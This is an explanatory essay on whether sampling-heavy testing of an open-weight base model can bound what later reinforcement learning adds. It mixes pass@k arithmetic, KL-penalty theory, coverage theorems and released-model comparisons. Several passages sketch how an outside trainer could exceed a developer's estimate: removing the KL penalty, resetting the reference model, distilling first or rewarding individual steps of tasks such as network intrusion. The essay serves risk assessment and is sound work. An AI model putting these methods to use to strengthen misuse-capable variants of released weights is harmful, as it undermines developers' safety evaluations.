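# Whether testing a base model hard before release can bound the risks of later reinforcement learning on it

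## What the proposal is and the terms it needs

An open-weight language model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Whoever has the weights can run the model without supervision and train it further. They can do this with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers and is trained to make the rewarded ones more likely. RL has driven much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming. A developer or regulator can test an open-weight model for safety before its release, but can't test the versions that other people will later train from it.

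One proposal is to test the base model harder before release. The developer draws hundreds or thousands of answers to each test question, fine-tunes the model on the dangerous subject, and treats the best result as an upper limit on what the model could do after later reinforcement learning (RL). The idea is plausible because *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL mostly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If RL does no more than that, this testing can reveal most of what an adversary could gain by training the model.

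The test has to come before release because nobody can recall copies of a model stored elsewhere, although hosting sites can take the model down, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in 2025, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, with the company's inability to do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Legal rules that apply above a threshold of training compute have a similar problem, since the training that matters may come after release.

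The developer also has to judge many possible models at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI, asks developers to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. The potential users it lists range from people with off-the-shelf tools to actors whose computing resources rival the developer's. The strongest variant that anybody shares matters more than the average one, because a well-funded group can train a dangerous variant and publish it for people with no training skill to download.

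Ordinary tests of the released model give only a lower bound on the worst case. Tse and colleagues hold that simulated attacks, in which the tester modifies the weights as an adversary would, provide tighter upper bounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes malicious fine-tuning in worst-case assessment. But a simulated attack that scores 60% proves only that 60% is achievable and doesn't rule out 80%. To treat the result as a ceiling, the tester must also assume that nobody else will find much that the simulated attack missed. The proposal takes this assumption from research on the limits of RL.

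### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Developers build language models in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict how text continues from billions or trillions of examples, and the result is called a base model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most of a model's core knowledge comes from this stage, but a base model only continues text, so it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may write the answer or more questions.

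Post-training makes the base model more useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked examples. Distillation is SFT on examples written by a stronger model, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no worked examples. It needs problems whose answers a program, the verifier, can mark right or wrong, such as an equation with a known solution or a coding task with automatic tests. Training repeats three steps. The model samples several answers to a problem, the verifier gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and an update of the weights makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. For problems *x* from a training set and answers *y* sampled from a model with weights θ, the aim is to maximise the expected reward:

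J(θ) = E_x E_y [ r(x, y) ]

In their controlled runs, Yue and colleagues used batches of 128 problems and sampled eight answers, or rollouts, to each.

The case for a ceiling is that the model in this loop learns only from answers it has produced itself. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.99^8, or about 92%. When all eight fail, an algorithm that compares answers within a group has nothing to reinforce. If the model never solves the problem, no group will ever contain a success. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports this pattern from a small run on an eight-billion-parameter model, where reward raised the success rate on a problem only once the model had sampled a success on it. This doesn't establish a ceiling, however, because each update changes the answers the model samples next, and practice on easier problems might let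 it start solving harder ones.

### One attempt and many

A model can look incapable on one attempt and capable on many. Suppose it solves a given problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1%, pass@1 is 1%, pass@100 is about 63.4%, and pass@1,000 is about 99.996%. The same model will therefore almost certainly fail if tested once and almost certainly succeed at least once if tested a thousand times. Rarer abilities take more attempts to detect. At p = 0.01%, a thousand attempts produce at least one success less than 10% of the time.

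Benchmarks average pass@k over many problems, and models with the same average at k = 1 can differ in ways that matter for RL. For example, two models might each score 1% on a hundred problems. The first solves one problem every time and never solves the rest, while the second solves each problem once in a hundred attempts on average. At k = 1,000, the first still scores 1% and the second scores nearly 100%, and only the second gives RL much to reinforce.

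In practice *p* is unknown, so researchers draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that *k* of those samples, chosen at random, include at least one correct one. This is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A run of failures leaves uncertainty about *p*, because a model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem will fail all of 256 attempts about 8% of the time.

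Pass@k also assumes that somebody recognises the right answer when it appears. Best-of-n does not assume this. The user samples *n* answers, and a selector, such as another model or a majority vote, picks one. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) uses "best-of-K" to explain pass@K, but the two are equal only if the selector picks a correct answer whenever the samples include one. At p = 1%, a thousand samples contain about ten correct answers, but a selector that picks at random succeeds only 1% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

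Someone misusing a model to break into a computer can test each candidate exploit on a copy of the target, but someone using it to grow a pathogen would need laboratory work to check each version of the instructions. RL helps both, because it makes correct answers more likely on the first attempt and so reduces the need for a selector. RL requires a verifier only during training, and only for the training problems.

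Sampling is one form of elicitation, which is any effort to get a model's best performance, including through prompting, tools or training. Base models need a lot of elicitation. Yue and colleagues gave theirs no worked examples in the prompt, to keep the comparison with RL-trained models even. The base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical text, but they still solved hard problems with enough samples. A safety tester does not need an even comparison and should give the base model every help.

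It is unsettled how much testers should help a model show what it can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that the right amount remains an open question. Since elicitation may include training, there is also a dispute over where drawing out an ability ends and adding one begins. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) rejects the habit of assigning one role to SFT and the other to RL. It says training creates a capability if it enlarges the set of behaviours that the model can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling and optimisation. A developer who wants a ceiling need not worry much about this dispute, because if fine-tuning before release teaches the model something new, the estimate comes out higher, which is an error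 on the safe side. The estimate is too low if an outsider's training achieves more than the developer's did.

### Three claims about the ceiling

Discussions of whether a base model "bounds" its RL-trained descendants often run together three claims, which need different evidence.

**(a) Solvability.** Every problem that the RL-trained model solves is one that the base model solves within an affordable number of samples.

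**(b) Score.** The elicited base model's score is at least as high as the later model's single-attempt score.

**(c) Risk.** The harm possible after RL stays below the estimate from the elicited base model plus a margin.

The word "affordable" is essential to the solvability claim. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary without it, as the set of problems that the model would solve at least once under unlimited sampling. RL then expands capability if it adds even one problem to that set, and only improves efficiency if it raises the single-attempt success rate on problems that both the base model and the RL-trained model can solve. But unlimited sampling counts too many problems as solvable. As Yue and colleagues point out, if the number of samples *k* is astronomically large, even random strings of words would eventually contain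 the right solution. They therefore base their argument on realistic values of *k*, such as 128 or 1,024. Claim (a) needs a similar limit, which ought to reflect how many samples a tester can pay for.

A single problem refutes claim (a) if the RL-trained model solves it reliably and the base model does not solve it within the stated budget. The test must give the base model enough room to finish its answers. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that tight length limits cut off the starting model's longer, less focused answers more often, which can create or hide a difference between the two models. The RL-trained model's success must also be repeatable. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model of a pair had solved when each model had eight attempts, and only 3.5% held up on resampling or reading. Most of the others were due to luck or bad marking.

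*AuXSpec* (2026), which describes a model trained to write formal specifications of programs, illustrates what a serious counterexample looks like. Within 256 samples, the RL-trained model solved 96.3% of problems and the model it started from solved 85.7%. The RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, with only one the other way round. So lopsided a count is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might have solved some of the 33 with more samples. RL also started from a fine-tuned model rather than a base model.

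Claim (b) compares totals and ignores which problems make them up. A single fair comparison refutes it if the RL-trained model scores higher on its first attempt than the base model does with all the elicitation the tester could apply. Suppose a base model solves 80 of 100 tasks at least once in a thousand attempts, and an RL-trained version solves 70 on its first attempt, five of them outside the original 80. The score claim holds by ten tasks, but the solvability claim is false because of those five. If the tester replaces pass@k with best-of-n and a poor selector, the base model's 80 may fall to 40, and the score claim then fails too.

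A correlation between the two scores would not establish claim (b). *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that base models with a higher pass@k generally have a higher pass@k after RL. This helps a developer predict which models will respond well to training, but a base model's score can be a good predictor of its score after RL and still be well below it, in which case it is not a ceiling.

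A release decision needs claim (c), which is the furthest from anything a benchmark measures. Tse and colleagues treat risk as depending on the setting in which people use a model, who might misuse it, its capabilities and society's ability to absorb the damage. Tests of a base model inform only the estimate of capability, and solvability can be a poor guide even to that. Suppose an operation has twenty steps, all of which must succeed. A model that manages each step 80% of the time completes the whole operation about 1% of the time. If RL raises the rate per step to 98%, the model completes it about 67% of the time. The base model could already complete the operation roughly once in 87 attempts, so RL has only sharpened an existing ability. But the danger from an attacker who gets one try at a live target has grown enormously. Whether claim (c) holds in this case depends on whether the developer's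 risk estimate used the 1% success rate or the near-certainty of at least one success in a thousand attempts.

Claim (c) can also hold where claim (a) fails, because the newly solvable problems may be harmless, as the 33 program specifications are. To refute claim (c), someone would have to train the released weights and show, on a credible test of dangerous capability, a result above the original estimate plus the margin. This is possible only if the developer stated the margin beforehand, because no result could refute the claim if the developer could widen the margin to fit it.

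### Base models and starting models

Much of the literature uses "base model" for whatever model an RL run began from. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, for instance, applies the term to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. "Starting model" is the safer term for such cases, with "base model" kept for a model fresh from pretraining. The starting points differ widely:

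| Study | Where RL began | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models, LLaMA-3.1-8B | None |
| Yue and colleagues, programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Instruction tuning; distillation |
| Yang | "Thinking" models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Distillation |
| *AuXSpec* | A fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model | Supervised fine-tuning |

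Yue and colleagues explain that RL straight from a base model tends to be unstable and less effective in programming and visual reasoning, so open projects in those fields usually begin from instruction-tuned models. Outsiders who train a released base model can apply RL to it directly or train it in other ways first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, which applies RL directly to a base model, alongside LongCat-Flash-Thinking, which first teaches the model to write long chains of reasoning.

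For a developer who releases a true base model, the distinction determines how much of the evidence applies. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems than the base model at every number of samples they tried. A study that starts from the distilled version and finds that RL lets it solve few new problems therefore leaves out the gains from distillation. An adversary can distill the base model and then apply RL, and may need only a thousand or so examples from a stronger model for the first step.

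The same caution applies to tests by developers. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before its release. They expected no dramatic change in its general abilities, because the model had already gone through extensive RL. A developer about to publish a base model cannot expect the same, because the first large gains from post-training are still to come. A test that samples the base model without distilling into it and then applying RL leaves out the most obvious thing an outsider would try.

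## Theory: what a base model's probabilities do and do not limit

In its strictest form, the solvability claim holds that RL can only produce answers that the base model could already produce. This is true of practically every language model, so it tells a developer nothing. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it computes a score *z* for every entry in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

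p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential of a finite number is positive, so no token has a probability of exactly zero. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is positive too. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model therefore has some chance of writing any finite answer that the generation rules permit. This includes a correct proof of any theorem, provided the proof fits within the length limit.

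The same is true of an untrained network, which would produce the random strings of words that Yue and colleagues mention. If it spreads probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it gives any particular 100-token answer a probability of 10^−500. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, also gives every short proof a nonzero probability, yet Wu and colleagues think RL is unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in it. Because this bound is the same for GPT-2 and the strongest current models, it can't help anyone decide which weights to publish.

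The word "affordable" in the solvability claim excludes such cases, as would setting a minimum probability. Wu and colleagues call a question accessible at a threshold ε if the model's total chance of giving any correct answer to it is above ε. Under this definition, RL can make a question accessible by raising the model's success rate on it from one in a billion to one in ten, without changing which answers are possible. A limit of *n* samples corresponds roughly to a threshold of 1/*n*.

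A test's results also depend on its sampling settings. Many testers let the model choose only among its most likely tokens, such as the smallest set whose probabilities together reach 95%. This sets the probability of every other token to zero, so the test can miss an answer that the same weights would sometimes produce without this restriction. Someone who downloads the weights can choose different settings.

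### The effect of a penalty for leaving the base model

Many RL runs subtract a penalty from the reward as the model drifts away from where it began. Under such a penalty, the base model's probabilities do limit what training can achieve, and the limit has an exact form. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖q) = E_π [ ln( π(y) / q(y) ) ]

where q(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer *y*, π(y) is the trained model's, and the average runs over the trained model's answers. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and its unit is the nat. If training makes a model always give an answer that it used to give once in a million attempts, the divergence on that question is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

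Take a single question that the base model answers correctly with probability *c*, with the reward R again either 1 or 0. Training then aims to maximise

E_π[R] − (1/β) KL(π‖q)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Wu and colleagues derive the optimum:

π*(y) = q(y) exp(βR(y)) / Z, with Z = 1 − c + c exp(β)

The proof starts by writing the objective in terms of π*, as (ln Z − KL(π‖π*)) / β. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

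In this formula, each correct answer gains a factor of exp(β), each wrong answer keeps its old weight, and Z rescales the total to 1. The rescaling affects right and wrong answers alike, so the odds of success rise by exactly exp(β):

π*(correct) / π*(wrong) = exp(β) · c / (1 − c)

With β = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and the result depends heavily on where the base model started:

| Base model's success rate | Success rate at the optimum, β = 10 |
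|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68.8% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% |

The optimum is pure sharpening. It raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a model that used one correct method 99 times as often as another will still do so. It also never lowers the success rate on a question. Wu and colleagues nevertheless find that released models lose more solvable questions through RL than they gain, so real training must depart from the formula. One reason is that a real model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that helps with one can hurt performance on another.

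Divergence also offers a way to compare RL with heavy sampling. Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of answers too, since the user sees only the selected one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that its divergence from the original model is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 5.93 nats for n = 1,024. Earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues refute that with a model that has two equally likely answers, one right and one wrong. Its true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* becomes.

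RL may need to go further. The least divergence that raises a success rate from *c* to ρ is

ρ ln(ρ/c) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − c))

Going from one in a million to 90% therefore takes at least 12.1 nats, about twice the most that best-of-1,024 can produce. Even if a later model were guaranteed to stay within 5.93 nats of its base, it could be far more capable than best-of-1,024 sampling suggested. On a question with a success rate of one in a million, best-of-1,024 finds a correct answer only about 0.1% of the time, and its actual divergence is about 0.006 nats. A trained model that diverged by the full 5.93 nats on this question could reach a success rate of about 48%.

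Nobody can guarantee such a limit for open weights, because the penalty is a term in the training code and an outsider can delete it. As β grows without bound, the optimum becomes the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers, and the success rate reaches 100% from any starting rate above zero.

An outsider can also keep the penalty but change the reference model from which it measures drift. Suppose β is 4, so that one round of training multiplies the odds of success by about 55. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, four rounds multiply the original odds by exp(16), or about 8.9 million, which raises a success rate of one in a million to 90%. ProRL, a published recipe for long RL runs, already resets the reference model periodically.

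### Problems on which every rollout fails

The optimum describes where training would end if it found the correct answers. In practice the model has to sample them first, which is a more serious obstacle for an outsider than the penalty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm, samples a group of *G* answers to each problem and compares their rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the comparison as

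A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of answer *i*, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is now a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The advantage A_i sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from answer *i*.

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, r̄ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33. The correct answer has an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4, so the model shifts towards the correct one. If all eight are wrong, every r_i equals r̄ and every advantage is zero, so RL has nothing to reinforce, although other terms in the objective, such as the penalty, can still move the weights. If all eight are correct, the advantages are also zero, but little remains to be learnt.

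For a problem with success rate *p*, the first correct answer takes 1/p samples on average. If *p* is one in a million and each group has eight samples, that is about 125,000 groups, nearly all of them useless for training. Once a success appears, the update makes the next one more likely, so most of the sampling happens before the first success.

A typical run doesn't search this deeply. With batches of 1,024 rollouts, as in Yue and colleagues' runs, a thousand updates produce about a million rollouts, or about 100 for each of 10,000 training problems. A tester would draw more than that per problem to measure pass@1,000 properly. This is a good argument for the ceiling as long as the later training is typical. But an outsider could use all million rollouts on one problem, and would then have a 63% chance of at least one success even if the base model solves it only once in a million attempts.

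With solutions from a stronger model, training does not have to wait for the model to sample a correct answer itself. Cai and colleagues identify the problems that a model solves only after many samples or not at all within 256. In each round of training, they fine-tune the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems and then return to ordinary GRPO. The zero-advantage argument therefore applies only to an outsider who relies on the model's own samples.

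### Theorems about coverage

Researchers have tried to prove that any RL method, however clever, must pay for what the base model lacks. Their central concept is coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient

C = max over prompts x and answers y of π*(y|x) / q(y|x)

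where π* is the optimal model under a KL penalty. If π* gives some answer half the time and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, C is at least 500,000. A high coefficient means poor coverage.

They consider algorithms that learn about the model only by sampling from it. Their main theorem constructs problems on which any such algorithm must either have the verifier check at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is hopeless when answers are long, or draw a number of samples of the order of

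min{ exp(λ²d/2), exp(1/(2λ)), C }

λ is the weight of the penalty, or 1/β in the earlier notation, and *d* is the number of features on which the model's choices depend. In the proof, there is a single good answer, which the algorithm isn't told and to which the base model gives little probability. The algorithm can either try settings of the model's weights until one makes the answer likely, which takes a number of attempts exponential in *d*, or sample from the base model about *C* times. The term containing only λ appears because a strong penalty keeps the optimum close to the base model, which keeps *C* low.

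The theorem limits samples and running time much more than the number of checks. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that draws many samples but submits only those that differ enough from the ones the verifier has already marked. The number of checks it needs doesn't depend on coverage. Poor coverage might therefore protect less than the 1/p rule suggests when sampling takes little compute but each check requires a laboratory experiment. The result assumes that the reward depends in a simple way on features the algorithm can observe, which may not be true of laboratory work.

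Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a setting closer to ordinary RLVR. Each question has one correct answer, a particular sequence of *N* tokens from a vocabulary of *k*, and the verifier marks only the finished sequence. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a variant of standard RL can raise that to 1 − ε after a number of checks of roughly

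(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

where ε is now the remaining error rate and γ measures how clearly the features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. The term 1/α is again the cost of waiting for a first success. If the base model does no better than random guessing, α is k^−N and the cost grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The average error over many questions depends on the ones the base model finds hardest. To bring it below 5%, training has to pay a cost set by the probability of a correct answer at the fifth percentile of questions. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case no method with access to the same base model and verifier can do substantially better.

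They illustrate this with a small artificial task with 128-token answers and questions in 32 clusters. For four of the clusters, the base model's chance of a correct answer was below 10^−12. After 4,000 updates with 1,024 samples each, using rewards for finished answers, the success rate on those four was still about zero, while clusters that started with higher chances had improved. They also drew 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B-Base and from its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B, and neither model answered any of the hardest questions correctly. The second result is weak evidence for a barrier, because a model with a success rate of one in a thousand would fail all 64 attempts about 94% of the time.

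The theorem that best fits the tester's method concerns only sampling. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure a model's coverage by the share of a good reference's answers that are at least *N* times rarer in the model. They prove that this share determines, up to constant factors, how far best-of-N sampling falls short of the reference. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary". They also warn against substituting pretraining loss, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. On a graph-reasoning task, a model's predictions kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse, so a tester who wants to know the coverage of a dangerous skill has to sample and check answers.

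None of these results gives a developer a guarantee. The lower bounds show that some problems are as hard as stated, but they can't show that a particular dangerous task is one of them. The proofs about RL also assume that training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features, while real training can change the features too. Foster and colleagues mention some evidence that post-training of large models behaves approximately like this simplified case, but they consider extending the results to general models perhaps the most important open question.

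### Learning a long task through its steps

The number of attempts RL needs grows exponentially with the number of steps because only finished answers are rewarded. If a task has 30 steps that must all succeed, and a base model independently succeeds at each one half the time, it completes the task with probability 0.5^30, or about once in 1.07 billion attempts. A tester who samples a thousand complete attempts has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of seeing a success, and almost all groups in RL on the complete task would have zero advantage.

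Now suppose that somebody trains the steps separately. At a success rate of 50%, all eight rollouts fail only once in 256 groups, so nearly every group teaches the model something. The gains then compound, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step operation:

| Success rate per step | Success rate on all 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1.07 billion |
| 80% | 0.12% |
| 90% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 21% |
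| 99% | 74% |

At 95% per step, the model completes the task about 21% of the time. Ordinary RL on the complete task can then continue the training, because about 86% of groups contain at least one success. On such a task, both the solvability claim and the score claim fail at any practical number of samples, although training has only sharpened thirty skills that the base model already had. A divergence limit would not have prevented this improvement either. Raising the success rate from one in 1.07 billion to 21% requires a divergence of at least 3.9 nats, less than the 5.93 nats that best-of-1,024 may use.

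The theory allows the same way around the limit. Foster and colleagues show that the coverage coefficient for single steps can be at most 2 while the coefficient for complete answers is at least 2^H, where *H* is the number of steps. The example above is the case with 30 steps. They give an algorithm whose computation depends on the smaller coefficient, if it can restart from a partly finished answer and the optimal model has a suitable step-by-step form. A step can be a single token or something larger, such as a lemma in a proof.

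Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu obtain a similar saving with a verifier that checks the answer after every token. If each of N tokens has k options, the worst-case number of checks grows with N·k instead of k^N. For 30 tokens with two options each, that is 60 instead of about a billion. In their artificial task, rewards for finished answers left average success at zero on four clusters, and step-by-step rewards raised it.

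This route needs a way to check partial progress. Programs often allow this because their parts can be tested separately, and formal proofs often do too. An intruder in a computer network can usually tell whether a stolen password works before moving on. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that the step-by-step verifier is always right, and leave open how to learn one efficiently where none exists. Training on shorter versions of a task can sometimes replace the verifier. A model that succeeds at each step 50% of the time will complete four consecutive steps about 6% of the time. That is enough for ordinary RL to begin, and the trainer can add steps as the model improves.

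A developer who tests only complete attempts can therefore miss abilities that testing individual steps would reveal with few samples. Twenty samples per step would be enough to show that this model succeeds at each step about half the time. The developer can also let the base model retry a step until a checker accepts it. With up to five tries per step, the model succeeds at each step 97% of the time and at the whole task 39% of the time without further training, so sampling only complete answers would underestimate even the unmodified base model.

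The weakest step deserves the most attention. If 29 steps succeed half the time and one succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that one step accounts for most of the training required. The estimate for the later model also depends on how far training could raise each step's success rate, which the theorems don't determine. In the table, the estimated success rate for the complete task is 4% if every step reaches 90% and 74% if every step reaches 99%.

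Multiplying the step rates can give an estimate that is too high or too low. The chance of completing a task is exactly the product of the chances of each step, given that all the earlier steps went right. But testers who measure a step in isolation usually give the model a clean starting point, such as a tidy program or a correct half of a proof. If the model's own earlier work is correct but long and confusing, the real rate for the next step is lower, and the product is too high. The product is also too high when steps pass their own checks but don't fit together, as when thirty parts of a program each work but expect data in different formats.

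Multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimates how often the model completes the whole task if a model that succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the others. Suppose the 50% success rate per step is an average over two equally common kinds of target, and the model manages every step on one kind and none on the other. It then completes the task half the time, while multiplying gives once in a billion attempts. Similarly, if the 5% failure rate that remains at each step after training comes from the same few targets, the model completes the task on nearly 95% of targets, while multiplying gives 21%.

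Testing the model on a few consecutive steps can show whether multiplying separate step rates gives too high or too low an estimate for the full task. If five steps are independent and each succeeds 50% of the time, a thousand attempts at all five should produce about 31 successes. If the model succeeds 200 times instead, success at some steps makes success at others more likely, and the estimate for the full task will be too low.

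## Comparisons of released models before and after reinforcement learning

When the weights from before and after training are both public, anyone can measure how much RL added to a base model, which theory doesn't settle. The tester draws many answers from each model and plots pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL has only made the model more reliable, its lead over the base model will be large at k = 1 and disappear as k grows. Some of the lead should remain if RL has made new problems solvable.

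Yue and colleagues, a team mainly from Tsinghua University, made the broadest comparison of this kind. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For mathematics, they used five base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one from Meta's LLaMA family. Most of the RL-trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, an open project that had trained these models with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers.

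The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to AIME24, the 30 questions of a 2024 American competition. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per problem on most of the easier sets and 1,024 on AIME24, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.6. The base model became less coherent above 1.0, while the RL-trained model performed about equally well at all the temperatures tested.

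The RL-trained models led at k = 1 on the mathematics benchmarks, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B averaged 43.4% on AIME24 while its base model averaged less than 10%, but even it fell behind as k increased. The curves for programming and for geometry problems with pictures followed the same pattern, although RL in those experiments began from instruction-tuned models.

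### Which problems each model solves

The solvability claim needs a comparison problem by problem, which Yue and colleagues made for Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRLZoo version:

| Solved at least once by | AIME24, 1,024 samples | MATH500, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Base model only | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| RL-trained model only | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 23.3% | 3.0% |

On AIME24, the RL-trained model solved 19 problems, and the base model solved the same 19 and four more. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, only the RL-trained model initially solved about five of the problems, but the base model solved those too when given 1,024 attempts. A fair comparison would also give the RL-trained model 1,024 attempts at the roughly 18 problems that only the base model had solved. Of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the RL-trained model solved 20,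 and its starting model had solved 19 of those 20.

These sets are small. If RL made 9% of problems of this kind newly solvable, a sample of 30 would still contain none about 6% of the time. Yue and colleagues write in their conclusion that current RLVR "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns", but in an appendix they make the weaker claim that it "rarely solves problems the base model cannot". The data support the weaker claim, which matters to a developer trying to bound the risks of later RL because one newly solvable problem could be the dangerous one.

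Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model would be likely to write the RL-trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln P(token t | problem, earlier tokens) )

where T is the number of tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. For two AIME24 problems, they drew 16 answers from each model and calculated the base model's perplexity on all of them. The RL-trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model found them about as predictable as its own more typical work. In a separate training run, the model's answers became steadily more predictable to the base model as RL continued.

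This evidence is weaker than the problem-by-problem counts because perplexity averages over tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual idea, and the base model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the token that introduces it. That token multiplies the solution's perplexity by only exp(13.8/1,000), or about 1.014. The test could therefore miss the one step that makes a problem practically unsolvable for the base model.

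### Six algorithms and a longer run

Released models differ in their training data and methods, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, using six RL algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) without a KL penalty. They measured how far each RL-trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256.

On 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems, the base model scored 69.1% at pass@256. The six RL-trained models scored between 23.8% and 28.1% on the first attempt, more than 40 points lower. On MATH500 the gap was 21 to 23 points. The score claim therefore holds by a wide margin in these runs, as long as the tester can recognise a correct answer among 256 attempts.

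The same runs give less support to the idea that a base model always outperforms its RL-trained versions given enough samples. On MATH500, all six RL-trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Three of the six also scored higher on the held-out Omni-MATH problems, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. These differences are too small to show that RL expanded the range of problems the model can solve, and are best read as ties.

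With longer training, the RL-trained model did fall behind. Yue and colleagues continued the GRPO run to 450 updates:

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

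Between updates 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. The model saw each of the 2,000 training problems dozens of times, and by the end it was probably learning those problems more than mathematics in general. Some of the drop in pass@256 may therefore come from the small training set, and a run with more varied problems could avoid that part of the drop.

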